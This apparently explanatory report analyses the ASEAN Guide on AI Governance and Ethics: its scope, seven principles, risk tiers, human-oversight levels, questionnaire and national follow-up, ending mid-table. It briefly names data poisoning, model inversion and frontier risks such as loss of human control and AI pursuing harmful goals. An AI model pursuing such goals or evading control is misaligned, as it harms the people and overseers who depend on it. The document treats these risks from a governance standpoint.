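# The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics: its seven principles, risk assessment and governance framework

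## What the Guide is, which systems it covers and what force it has

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics is a set of voluntary recommendations for organisations in Southeast Asia that build or use artificial intelligence. It contains seven principles, a framework for governing AI inside an organisation and a questionnaire for assessing risk. The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed it in February 2024. ASEAN's ten members at the time were Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Timor-Leste joined in October 2025.

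ASEAN is an association of sovereign governments with no legislature. Its Charter commits members to decide by consultation and consensus, so one government can usually hold up a text. Any regional document on AI therefore had to suit countries at very different stages. Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, a study for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, found that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had written specific AI governance policies. Four other members only mentioned the subject in broader digital or AI strategies, while Brunei and Laos had no policy and no sign of one in related plans.

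### Origin and drafting

The Guide began with the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, the bloc's programme for its digital economy. Enabling Action 2.7 of that plan proposed a regional policy to deliver best-practice guidance on AI governance and ethics. ASEAN cites Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (second edition, January 2020) and the OECD's 2019 AI recommendation as examples of existing guidance from governments and international bodies. It names UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the European Union's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI as references for drafting the Guide.

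Those EU guidelines were advisory, but by 2023 the EU was moving to a binding statute, the AI Act. According to Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*, published in October 2023, EU officials had toured Asian capitals to persuade governments to adopt similar rules, including duties to disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content. The reporters had seen a confidential draft of the Guide, which was instead voluntary and left the details of risk assessment and staff training to companies and local regulators. A European Commission spokesperson said the EU wanted similar principles but was not seeking full harmonisation.

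Meta, IBM and Google received the draft for feedback. IBM's head of government affairs in Asia welcomed its similarity to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST; the other two companies did not comment. Receiving the draft gave the companies a chance to shape the text, but it is not evidence that they changed it. Fong records that the drafters also sought views from all member states, ASEAN's dialogue partners (outside powers with formal ties to the bloc) and industry. The digital ministers endorsed the Guide at their fourth meeting, which ended on 2 February 2024.

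### Does the Guide apply to a given system?

An organisation has to settle four things before it turns to the principles.

The Guide covers "traditional" AI, which classifies, predicts or recommends, such as a model that estimates whether a borrower will default. Its stated scope excludes generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or other content in response to prompts, such as a chatbot that drafts advertising copy. The Guide contrasts the two kinds only near the end, in advice to policymakers. Its list of definitions does not distinguish them and defines an AI system by its outputs (predictions, recommendations or decisions that serve a given set of objectives).

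Systems that combine traditional and generative AI are harder to classify. Suppose a bank uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read loan applications and return a credit score. The system uses generative technology to produce a traditional AI output. The Guide has no rule for this, and one of its illustrations describes the Singapore government's guidelines for products built on large language models, which makes the distinction less clear. The bank would do best to apply the Guide in full, since the score helps decide someone's loan application, and to address the risks of generative AI as well.

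The Guide is for "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". This wording is ambiguous about dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military ends. The Guide covers dual-use systems if "non-" applies only to "military", but excludes them if it applies to "military or dual-use" together. A company that sells image recognition for crop-surveying drones, which an army could also fly, cannot tell from the wording whether the Guide covers its product. Purely military systems are excluded on either reading. "Commercial" does not rule out government use, since two of the six use cases come from Singaporean government bodies and the conclusion offers the Guide to government agencies as well as companies.

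An organisation can be a developer, a deployer or both. ASEAN defines a developer as an entity that designs, codes or produces an AI system, and a deployer as an entity that uses or implements one, whether an in-house team or a third party developed it. A hospital that buys software to predict cardiac arrest is a deployer, and a hospital whose own engineers write the software is both. The Guide's recommendations often apply to only one of these roles. A deployer that buys its system also depends on the developer for information, and under the Guide, the two should work together on transparency. A "user" is any person or entity that interacts with the system and can be affected by its decisions, which would include the doctors who read the hospital software's prediction.

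Developers and deployers must obey national law, including constitutions and sector-specific rules, and ASEAN states that the Guide does not replace any existing or upcoming law. A firm must consider the law wherever its system will run, as well as the law of its home jurisdiction. For example, a company that deploys an automated content filter in Thailand must take account of Thai laws against criticising the monarchy, which Reuters cited as an example of how much rules differ across the region.

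The Guide is not legally binding. It ends with the statement that member states, developers and deployers "are recommended to apply, on voluntary basis, the provisions in this Guide", and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A customer could make its provisions binding by writing them into a contract, but the legal force would then come from the contract.

### What the document contains

- An introduction with the objectives, assumptions, audience and definitions.
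- Seven guiding principles, from transparency to robustness.
- A governance framework in four parts: internal governance structures, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders.
- Five national recommendations: train AI talent and the wider workforce; support AI innovation and investment in start-ups; fund research and development; promote tools that help businesses implement the Guide; raise citizens' awareness of AI's effects.
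- Three regional recommendations: set up an ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance; adapt the Guide to generative AI; compile a compendium of use cases.
- Annex A, a risk impact assessment in the form of a questionnaire, and Annex B, with the six use cases.

The national recommendations are mostly about building capacity. The Guide suggests subsidised courses, open government data, grants for start-ups, and sandboxes in which researchers can pilot products under a regulator's supervision. The tools it names include AI Verify, a Singaporean toolkit that runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. None of the five recommendations calls for an AI law, although the Guide encourages local authorities to refer to it when they make policy.

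The recommendation on generative AI led to a second document, the Expanded Guide of 2025. It discusses six risks that the Guide had already listed: plausible mistakes that people take for human judgement, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of intellectual property, leaks of private data, and inherited bias. It adds "frontier" risks, such as help with building weapons, loss of human control and AI that pursues goals harmful to people, along with systemic ones such as job losses and energy use, and describes these as not widespread in ASEAN at the time. Its policy recommendations cover nine areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (ways of tracing where content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. All of them address policymakers at the ASEAN level,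 and the text expressly leaves out recommendations to national governments. The Expanded Guide discusses how the seven principles apply to generative AI and keeps the definitions and practices of 2024 unless it specifies otherwise, but it has no procedure of its own for a company that builds a chatbot.

### The argument over voluntary rules

Fong argues that ASEAN's circumstances justify a light-touch approach. ASEAN has no central body to pass a statute, and its members differ widely in digital development and in their capacity to regulate, so a more ambitious text would have been unsuitable. But AI services cross borders, and countries need a minimum set of shared safeguards if their systems and rules are to work together. A voluntary guide can supply that minimum and give governments that have not started on AI governance a place to begin.

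Officials and companies also appealed to innovation. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had pushed for regulation too quickly, before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. Technology executives said that a hands-off approach would limit the burden of compliance in a region where local laws were already complex. Their firms would bear that burden, which is a reason to discount their view somewhat, but the region does have a patchwork of local laws.

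The Guide has no enforcement mechanism, so it may change nothing. Fong thinks the light-touch approach is right for the region but concedes that it could make the Guide ineffective, and reports that even national guidelines struggle with implementation, "not to mention the enforcement". The Guide gives no right of complaint to someone refused a loan by a biased model. Fong therefore wants governments to focus more on remedies after the fact, such as legal recourse when AI-generated material infringes intellectual property.

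Organisations do not have to report whether they follow the Guide, so it is hard to establish how many do. Government actions since 2024 are easier to observe.

### What governments have done since

Brunei is the clearest case of adoption. It had no AI governance policy when Fong surveyed the region. In April 2025, the country's Authority for Info-communications Technology Industry (AITI) released a national guide, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Brunei Releases Voluntary AI Guidelines to Enhance Responsibility and Trust* (2025). AITI's *Guide on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Ethics for Brunei Darussalam* cites the ASEAN text as the source of its definitions of developer, deployer, user and AI system, and says in a footnote that its seven principles "cite elements" of the regional ones. Its passage on fairness repeats a sentence of the ASEAN Guide almost word for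 word, with "organisations" in place of "deployers".

AITI also changed the regional text. It asked for alignment with Melayu Islam Beraja, the national philosophy of Malay Islamic monarchy, and with the Maqasid of Shariah, the higher purposes of Islamic law. It made its guide "technology-agnostic", which removes the restriction to traditional AI. A second edition followed in 2026, and The Star's *Brunei ramps up efforts to ensure ethical AI practices* (2026) reports that it covers the risks of generative AI. The regional text thus served the purpose Fong hoped it would for a country starting from nothing. Brunei has also kept to the voluntary model. In The Scoop's *AI will be central to next digital master plan* (2025), an AITI executive called the country's approach "flexible and innovation-friendly" and denied that this meant it was not serious about governing AI.

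Malaysia's science ministry, MOSTI, issued voluntary guidelines in 2024 that also rest on seven principles, but the match with the ASEAN Guide is a coincidence, or at most a sign of common sources. MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* traces its principles to a national roadmap of August 2022, some eighteen months before ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide, and presents them as support for UNESCO's recommendation. It mentions the ASEAN Guide as part of the regional background but omits it from a table that benchmarks guidance from the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission, Britain, the United States and Japan. The Malaysian government does offer the ASEAN Guide to organisations alongside its own guidelines.

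Since late 2025 some members have turned to binding law. Vietnam, which in Fong's survey had only touched on AI governance in wider plans, went furthest. Its National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers must classify their systems as high, medium or low risk before deployment, as VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* explains. Much of the law's conceptual apparatus comes from the EU AI Act, according to *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026) is more guarded. It notes the borrowed terms but also many discrepancies, as well as vague points that the government has yet to clarify. The ASEAN Guide also recommends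 a risk-based approach, but because the EU Act does too, the resemblance alone is no evidence that Vietnamese lawmakers relied on the Guide.

Malaysia is preparing an AI law. Its National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July 2026 that proposes regulating AI systems across their whole lifecycle, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026). The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expects to table the bill in early 2027, with stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). In November he told parliament that the bill would also create a mechanism for reporting AI incidents, so that the government could spot patterns of risk, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Thailand has been moving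 towards legislation for longer. Fong already described attempts there to make rules binding through mandatory standards, and in 2025 the country's Electronic Transactions Development Agency put draft principles for an AI law out to public consultation.

None of this contradicts the Guide, which expressly makes room for "upcoming laws". It does count against the officials who thought regulation premature, since two or three of the region's governments evidently no longer think so. Companies' duties also now differ by country. A lender that runs the same credit-scoring model in Brunei and Vietnam can treat the Guide and its Bruneian adaptation as good practice in Brunei, but is subject to a statute in Vietnam. If the model was already in operation when the Vietnamese law took effect, the grace period for finance ends on 1 September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie.

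## What the seven principles ask of developers and deployers

The ASEAN Guide addresses most of its seven principles to deployers, even where only the developer has the information needed to follow them. The principles are voluntary and set no threshold for meeting them, so each organisation has to decide what evidence would show that it has done so.

### Transparency and explainability

Transparency means that deployers should disclose when they use an AI system, what part it plays in a decision, what kind of data it uses and for what purpose, so that people can choose whether to use the service. ASEAN gives the example of an online shop that tells customers its recommendation algorithm draws on their purchase history. The shop could show that it had complied by keeping a dated copy of the notice and a record of where customers saw it.

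Explainability is the ability to communicate the reasoning behind a system's decision so that a range of people can understand it. Developers and deployers share this task. In the Guide's example, a hospital uses AI to predict cardiac arrest and tells its medical staff which factors most influenced the prediction, such as age or blood pressure. The doctors can then weigh the prediction against what they know of the patient. As evidence of explainability, the hospital could store the factors with each prediction and ask a few doctors whether they understood them.

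Different audiences need different explanations. Data scientists can use tools such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. For laypeople, ASEAN suggests comparisons with similar users, or counterfactuals. For example, a bank could tell a borrower that it would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. The counterfactual is probably more useful to the borrower because it shows what to change, but it reveals little about the rest of the model.

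### Fallbacks for systems that nobody can explain

Some models are "black boxes", so complex that even experts cannot trace how they reach a result. ASEAN accepts substitutes for these, which its risk questionnaire calls "lesser alternatives":

- An outcome-based explanation describes the results of a decision and their effects on people, and leaves out the model's inner workings. A bank might tell an applicant that a low score sends the application to a loan officer.
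- A repeatability record documents that the system gives the same result in the same scenario.
- An audit trail documents how the developer built the system and how the system reached its decisions. It can include a recorder that captures all incoming data. A full history of the data, from its origin through processing to storage, lets an auditor examine the system later.
- A model card is a short document that comes with a trained model. It discloses the context in which the developer meant people to use the model and how the developer evaluated its performance.

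An audit trail lets an investigator establish which data went into a system and which score came out, and a model card can show that a bank used a model for something its developer never intended. Records like these don't tell a refused borrower the reason for the refusal, so a deployer should present them only as evidence about the quality of the system. When a deployer buys a system, ASEAN suggests that the contract commit the developer to helping with these records.

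### Repeatability and counterfactual fairness

The ASEAN Guide lists repeatability assessments and counterfactual fairness testing as two practices that demonstrate repeatability. A system is repeatable if the same input, under the same conditions, always produces the same result. Counterfactual fairness testing measures fairness rather than repeatability, because it checks whether the system would have made the same decision about a person if a protected trait, such as gender or ethnicity, had been different.

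Let f(x, a) be the system's decision for an applicant with protected trait a and other data x. Repeatability requires f(x, a) to be the same on every run. Counterfactual fairness requires f(x, a) = f(x′, a′), where a′ is a different value of the trait and x′ is the other data the applicant would have had if the trait were a′.

Suppose a lender approves every score of 650 or more, and its model deducts 30 points from women. A woman whose income and debts earn her 670 points ends up with 640. The lender runs her application 100 times and gets 640 each time, so the model passes the repeatability test. But when the lender changes only the gender on the application, the score rises to 670 and the model approves the loan, so it fails the fairness test.

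A second model ignores gender but adds or subtracts 10 points at random. It is not repeatable, because an applicant with 650 points gets 660 on about half the runs and 640 on the others. But it is counterfactually fair in the sense that a man and a woman with the same application have the same chance of approval.

A lender that files both tests under "repeatability" could therefore miss discrimination that its model applies consistently. It should record the results separately and use the counterfactual test to assess fairness.

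The example is simple because gender affects nothing else in the application, so x′ equals x. In practice, a woman may earn less because employers discriminate. Her income would then also differ in the counterfactual case, and a tester who switches only the gender field would miss this. A full test needs a model of what causes what, a difficulty the Guide does not discuss.

### Fairness and equity

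Deployers should have safeguards to keep algorithmic decisions from worsening existing discrimination or injustice between demographic groups. ASEAN asks them to test regularly for bias, correct any bias they confirm, and have people check the algorithms and their outputs. Training data should be diverse and representative. For example, the training and test data for a system used in education should include students of different genders and ethnicities. A table comparing the make-up of the data with population statistics would show how representative it is, and error rates for each group would show whether the system works equally well for all of them.

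Representative data are not enough, because bias has other sources. The Guide lists six types, which an adaptive learning system for schools can illustrate:

- Representation bias: the training data poorly match the population that the system serves. The developer collected data only from city schools.
- Societal bias: the system reproduces human prejudice. Teachers used to steer girls away from advanced mathematics, and the system learns to do the same.
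- Labelling bias: the people who label the data make subjective judgements. Markers disagree about what makes a good essay.
- Measurement bias: the data stand in for the quantity of interest and leave out important factors. Test scores represent understanding but also reflect how well a student copes with exams.
- Activity bias: the data come only from the most active users. The system learns from students who log in every day.
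- Proxy bias: the developer leaves out a protected trait, but other data correlate with it. Home language can reveal ethnicity.

Elsewhere ASEAN warns of reinforcement bias, which can arise when a system learns from its own outputs. If the learning system mistakenly gives girls easier exercises and then trains on the results, its training data will include the effects of that mistake.

The Guide says developers and deployers should reasonably avoid using gender, ethnicity and similar traits to drive decisions, but encourages them to use those traits to test outcomes. Proxy bias helps explain this advice. A model can still infer gender from other data after the gender column is deleted, and without that column, developers and deployers lose the means of detecting any resulting bias. Suppose a bank approves 300 of 500 male applicants and 200 of 500 female applicants. It can calculate the approval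 rates of 60% and 40% only if it knows the applicants' gender. The gap does not prove unjust bias, since the two groups' debts may differ, but it gives the bank a reason to investigate.

ASEAN leaves the choice of fairness measure to the organisation. If men and women in the data repay loans at different rates, a bank that applies the same risk threshold to everyone will usually approve them at different rates. Its lending can then meet a fairness test based on equal thresholds but fail one based on equal approval rates. The bank should choose its measure and the largest acceptable gap before it sees the results.

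### Security and safety

Safety means protecting developers, deployers, users and the public by assessing risks and mitigating known ones. If a system makes an unsafe decision, a person must be able to intervene or the system must be able to disengage safely. Fong compares such mechanisms to a circuit breaker. In ASEAN's example, developers and deployers of self-driving cars should make it easy for the driver to resume manual driving at any time. A log of takeover tests, with the road conditions and the time each driver needed to regain control, would be better evidence of this than a statement that the car has a manual mode. Before deployment, deployers should also assess risks, carry out relevant testing or certification, and choose a suitable level of human control.

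Security means protection against attack. AI systems need the usual precautions, such as software updates, access controls and an incident response plan, but they are also open to attacks specific to AI. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct the personal data it was trained on. ASEAN also mentions attacks on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and one of them can send misleading updates. Deployers should work with developers on encryption and authentication, and draw up a minimum list of security tests. They could document this work in dated test reports that include the fix for each weakness.

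### Human-centricity

AI systems should respect "human-centred values" and pursue benefits for society, which ASEAN says include well-being, nutrition and happiness. They should not take advantage of vulnerable people. This principle is the vaguest of the seven because almost any commercial product benefits somebody.

Under the ASEAN Guide, developers and deployers should avoid dark patterns, which are design techniques that trick people into decisions they would not otherwise have made. ASEAN's example is a default option that disregards the user's interests, such as one that shares their data or tracks their other online activities. A reviewer can check for such defaults by opening a new account and recording every setting before changing any.

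Under this principle, deployers should also study how people use and perceive a system. ASEAN suggests, as one method, a trial with a small group of internal users from varied backgrounds. Such a trial is cheap, but it may miss the people the principle is meant to protect. A bank's employees, for example, know more about banking than many of its customers do. Deployers should also assess the effect on jobs and consider how to redesign them. The guide says only that AI should not "unduly" disrupt employment "without proper assessment", so a company that assessed the effects and then cut the jobs could argue that it had complied.

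### Privacy and data governance

Developers and deployers should protect personal data and maintain the quality and integrity of all data for as long as the system runs. They need rules on who may access data and when, consent or another legal basis for using personal data, and a reason for each item they collect. ASEAN recommends data protection impact assessments, which examine how a system affects people's privacy, but warns that they are too narrow to serve as an AI risk assessment. Developers and deployers could show that they meet these expectations with a completed data protection impact assessment and a record of the legal basis for each dataset.

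ASEAN also encourages investment in technologies that allow organisations to use data without exposing it. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise. In its standard form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, which could let a customer prove that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

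The principle relies heavily on national data protection laws, of which the Guide lists six examples, but those laws have gaps in how they cover AI. According to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (2025), Indonesia was the only ASEAN country whose law referred to automated decision-making, and it had not yet set up the authority to implement that law. Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore excluded public agencies from their main data protection laws and governed them by separate rules. An organisation that automates decisions about people may therefore have to do little to comply with the law.

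### Accountability and integrity

Deployers are accountable for the decisions their AI systems make and for compliance with laws, internal policies and ethical principles. ASEAN asks organisations to set out clearly who is responsible for what. If a system malfunctions or someone misuses it, the people responsible should act to prevent it from happening again. At a minimum, the organisation should document and correct errors and unethical outcomes.

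The Guide gives no example of this principle, but the hospital can serve as one. If its cardiac arrest predictor misses a patient, the hospital cannot simply blame the software company, although their contract may divide the liability between them. An error log would show whether the hospital had met the principle, provided that each entry records the person responsible, the correction and the date. An empty log is poor evidence of compliance, since it may only mean that nobody checked for errors.

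### Robustness and reliability

A robust system copes with errors, unexpected input and stressful conditions, and a reliable one gives consistent results across a range of situations. The ASEAN Guide asks deployers to test rigorously for both qualities before deployment and to keep records of data sources and processing steps, which help them trace faults. It acknowledges that no AI system is infallible and asks for consistent results only "where possible".

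Robustness is a stronger requirement than repeatability, which concerns a single input. Suppose a nurse enters a blood pressure of 1,200 instead of 120. A repeatable predictor may return the same absurd score every time, while a robust one would reject the figure or prompt the nurse to check it. A useful test report would list the faulty inputs the team tried, along with the desired and actual response to each.

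### Where the principles conflict

ASEAN admits that explaining how an AI system works can do harm. A bank that published how its fraud detection works would help criminals evade it. Explanations can also expose trade secrets, such as the trading algorithms of automated investment advisers. The Guide calls for an "appropriate balance" between transparency and intellectual property but gives no test for finding one, so a company that wants secrecy decides for itself whether it is justified.

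A company can often give the public the information it needs without disclosing everything an auditor needs. A bank that blocks a payment can tell the customer that an automated check flagged it and how to have a person review it, without revealing the rule. It can show the rule to an auditor in confidence. The ASEAN Guide supports this approach, noting that a system can be open to audit without the deployer publishing confidential information.

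Developers may also be unable to make a complex system explainable, repeatable, reproducible and robust all at once. ASEAN advises them to set priorities by asking which functions affect users most and which measures would build the most trust. The first criterion is sensible, but the second is riskier because a friendly explanation can raise users' trust in an untrustworthy system.

The Guide asks developers to minimise sensitive data but does not acknowledge that this privacy measure conflicts with fairness testing. A bank, for example, cannot compare outcomes by ethnicity unless it knows or estimates its customers' ethnicity. If national law allows the bank to collect ethnicity data, it could keep the data in a separate file that only the testers can open.

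### How the list compares with the OECD and EU principles

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the seven principles as similar to the OECD's, which is right for most of them. The OECD's 2019 recommendation has five principles and the EU's 2019 guidelines have seven requirements. They match the Guide's principles roughly as follows.

| ASEAN Guide | OECD, 2019 | EU guidelines, 2019 |
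|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Fairness and equity | Human-centred values and fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Security and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Human-centricity | Human-centred values and fairness; inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Human agency and oversight; societal and environmental well-being |
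| Privacy and data governance | Part of human-centred values and fairness | Privacy and data governance |
| Accountability and integrity | Accountability | Accountability |
| Robustness and reliability | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety |

The match is loosest for human-centricity. The EU made human oversight a requirement in its own right, whereas ASEAN deals with it mainly in the governance framework. The OECD and the EU also included the environment in a principle. In the Guide it appears only under operations, where ASEAN suggests estimating a system's energy consumption, keeping it within an unspecified "appropriate range" and storing no more data than necessary. National policies did little to fill this gap. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy found that no ASEAN country required the environmental assessments across an AI system's lifecycle that UNESCO's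 recommendation calls for.

### The absence of human rights

The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the Guide. The closest wording is "human-centred values", which ASEAN does not define, and a mention of the rights of data subjects and children in the advice to governments on data protection. By contrast, the OECD principles call for respect for human rights, and the EU guidelines and UNESCO's recommendation are founded on them. All three were published before the Guide, so its drafters could have used the same language.

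The omission matters in practice. Suppose a company sells a city government cameras that identify people at demonstrations. The city puts up notices, the system is equally accurate for every ethnic group, the data are secure and national law permits the cameras. The system could satisfy the principles on transparency, fairness, security and privacy and still deter people from demonstrating. The human-centricity principle might count against the system, but the company could reply that public safety benefits society. If a principle named freedom of assembly, the company would at least have to consider the effect on demonstrators.

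Civil society groups have criticised ASEAN's digital policy more broadly. In February 2026 Access Now, EngageMedia, FORUM-ASIA, Oxfam and the Wikimedia Foundation published a review of more than 16 ASEAN documents on the subject. According to Oxfam's *Rights at the Core* (2026), the review found that ASEAN's digital ambitions did not match its promises on equity and inclusion, and that civil society had little part in the main processes. The groups want ASEAN's human rights commission to develop a regional AI framework centred on human rights and guidelines on the right to opt out. In Oxfam's *ASEAN in the Digital Age* (2026), Darika Bamrungchok of Access Now accepts that ASEAN's history and institutions explain its focus on the digital economy, but says human rights "must not be treated as a sideline".

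The usual defence is that the text had to suit countries with very different legal and cultural systems. ASEAN tells deployers to consider local norms and values, because a product or topic acceptable in one country may be unacceptable in another. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* interprets the Guide partly as a recognition that members have different systems of governance. An article on LawTech.Asia argues that the region should not mimic the rules of the EU, China or the United States. None of these was written to answer the rights groups, but together they make a reasonable case for a flexible text.

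The defence is weaker as an explanation for leaving out human rights altogether. Every ASEAN member had already adopted UNESCO's recommendation, which even calls for bans on mass surveillance and social scoring. ASEAN's leaders had also adopted a Human Rights Declaration in 2012. That declaration makes the realisation of rights depend on national and regional context, so a reference to it would have required little of governments and given citizens little protection, but it would have prompted companies to consider human rights. Companies that want to do so anyway can add UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which evaluates public and private AI systems before deployment.

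## Assessing risk and choosing the level of human control

Under the Guide, the more harm an AI system could do, the more control people should keep over it. The deployer estimates the harm, assigns the system to a risk tier and chooses one of three levels of human involvement. The Guide sets no numerical thresholds, and its wording is unclear about some combinations of severity and probability.

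### From the objective to a risk tier

The deployer first states the system's purpose, such as making decisions more consistent, lowering costs or giving customers more choice. It checks this purpose against the seven principles and weighs it against the risks, considering its own corporate values and local norms.

It then estimates how severe the harm could be, how many people the system could affect and how likely harm is. Relevant factors include the effects on people's livelihoods, market integrity and privacy, and how lasting or reversible the harm would be. The threshold for severe harm depends on the sector, and should be lower for a system that helps doctors make diagnoses than for one that recommends products in an online shop. Some harms appear only at scale. For example, if many investors use the same stock-picking system, they may buy and sell together and make the market more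 volatile.

Next, the deployer places the system on the risk matrix, a two-by-two grid with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. The number of people affected has no axis, so the deployer has to count it as part of severity or probability. There are three tiers:

- Minimal risk means low severity and low probability. The system can run with minimal human intervention, but the deployer should still be open about its use.
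- Medium risk has no definition in terms of the matrix. People should have full or supervisory control, depending on the system and the industry.
- High risk means high severity "and/or" high probability. People should evaluate the system carefully and control it closely, so that it cannot make dangerous decisions on its own.

### The three levels of human involvement

In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI only recommends and a person makes each decision, as when a doctor consults a model's prediction but makes the diagnosis. In a human-over-the-loop system, the AI acts while a person supervises and can intervene, like a driver who keeps their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. In a human-out-of-the-loop system, the AI decides and acts with no option of human override, as when an online shop's algorithm chooses which products to show. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*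 (2026) uses different definitions. There, a supervisor who handles exceptions is "on the loop", while "over the loop" means setting objectives and reviewing overall performance.

The ASEAN Guide generally advises a human-in-the-loop approach where both the severity and the probability of harm are high. But it defines high risk more broadly, as high severity "and/or" high probability, so it is unclear whether the advice also applies to the two cells of the matrix where only one is high.

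| Severity | Probability | Tier if "or" is enough | Tier if both must be high | Advice on human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | Human-in-the-loop |
| High | Low | High | Presumably medium | Unsettled |
| Low | High | High | Presumably medium | Unsettled |
| Low | Low | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal intervention |

If one high factor is enough, as the word "or" implies, three of the four cells are high risk and none is left for the medium tier. Requiring both factors to be high would leave room for a medium tier but contradict the word "or". The US-ASEAN Business Council summarises the advice as a human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems. Under the broader definition, that would require a person to make every decision in three of the four cells.

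The Guide's examples suggest something less strict. Its example of human-over-the-loop is a self-driving car, which can kill people, however rarely. Its example of human-out-of-the-loop is a shopping algorithm, which may often recommend things nobody wants but does little harm when it does. A sensible reading is that severe but unlikely harm calls for at least supervision, while likely but trivial harm may not.

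The deployer then adjusts for the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether human review is feasible. It should give special consideration to vulnerable and marginalised groups, and consider whether the AI's output is the only basis for a decision or one of several factors. ASEAN notes that a human-in-the-loop approach would be unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. The lack of timely human review doesn't make a system less dangerous, so a trading firm needs another safeguard, such as a cap on losses that shuts the system down.

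Finally, the deployer documents the assessment, records how the system and its users behave, and repeats the process as the system or its risks change.

### An invented example: a lender

Suppose a lender uses a model to screen 40,000 applications a year for small consumer loans. The model refuses 12,000 of them, including 1,200 that met the lender's criteria. These mistaken refusals make up 3% of all applications and 10% of refusals.

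The lender cannot discover these errors from repayment records, because the people it refuses have no loan to repay. It could estimate how many there are by asking experienced loan officers to reassess a random sample of refusals without seeing the model's score.

Suppose the lender rates the severity as low, since the sums are small and applicants can try elsewhere. If it counts only probabilities above 5% as high, the 3% error rate is low and the system is minimal risk. With a 1% threshold, the same error rate is high, and the system is high risk under the broad definition. The lender could reasonably choose 5% because its loan officers used to make mistakes at about that rate, or 1% because even a small error rate affects hundreds of people.

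The result also depends on which probability the lender measures, and the Guide does not specify one. The error rate among refusals is 10%, which exceeds both thresholds, and the chance that the model will wrongly refuse at least one person this year is close to 100%.

If small businesses needed the loans to survive, the lender would probably rate the severity as high. The 5% threshold would then put the system in one of the unsettled cells, and the 1% threshold where ASEAN advises a human-in-the-loop. A lender that wants to automate has a reason to choose whichever threshold allows automation, so it should set its thresholds and its measure of probability before it sees the error rate.

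### What human control would cost

If a loan officer spends five minutes on each case, the cost of review depends mainly on which cases the lender selects.

| Cases reviewed | Number a year | Hours a year | Wrongful refusals that an officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 40,000 | 3,333 | All 1,200 |
| All refusals | 12,000 | 1,000 | All 1,200 |
| The 15% that are borderline | 6,000 | 500 | Only those that are borderline |

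Reviewing every decision would take roughly two full-time employees. Reviewing only borderline cases would take 500 hours but leave the other 34,000 decisions to the machine. Singapore's self-assessment guide, the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), suggests a version of this for human-over-the-loop systems, in which staff review a result when the model's statistical confidence falls below a threshold. But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong result. If it has learned to mark down everyone from a poor district, it may refuse them with high confidence. If half of the wrongful refusals are not borderline, no officer will see those 600.

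Reviewing all refusals is probably the best option for this lender, since wrongful refusal is the harm it is trying to prevent. Mistaken approvals would still go through, including some loans that borrowers cannot afford, so the lender should also check a sample of approvals.

### The questionnaire in Annex A

The risk impact assessment in Annex A is a form for documenting these judgements. It has 39 questions: four on objectives, four on internal governance, four on human involvement, 23 on operations and four on stakeholders. Most come with suggested practices. The form has no score, pass mark or required sign-off, so a deployer could answer "no" to every yes/no question and still complete it.

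ASEAN adapted the questionnaire from the Singaporean guide, which has 64 questions, but left out some that matter to people affected by AI decisions. The World Economic Forum version includes questions on whether users can request a review of important AI decisions about them and whether the organisation discloses if a decision is reversible. Annex A has neither, although ASEAN treats recourse and reversibility as factors in choosing the level of control. The closest question in Annex A is about channels for feedback and enquiries. ASEAN also dropped the label "Relevant only in limited scenarios", which helped organisations decide where to start.

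The form sets no standard for a good answer, so its value depends on how specific the answers are. The lender might answer four of the questions as follows.

| Question, in brief | Weak answer | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are the probability and severity of harm? | "Low. The model is very accurate." | "Officers reassessed 600 random refusals in March and found 60 wrong. That implies about 1,200 a year. Each person loses access to a small loan until we correct the error." |
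| What level of human involvement is appropriate? | "We keep a human in the loop." | "An officer decides every refusal before we notify the applicant, and can overrule the model without a manager's consent. We log the model's recommendation and the officer's decision." |
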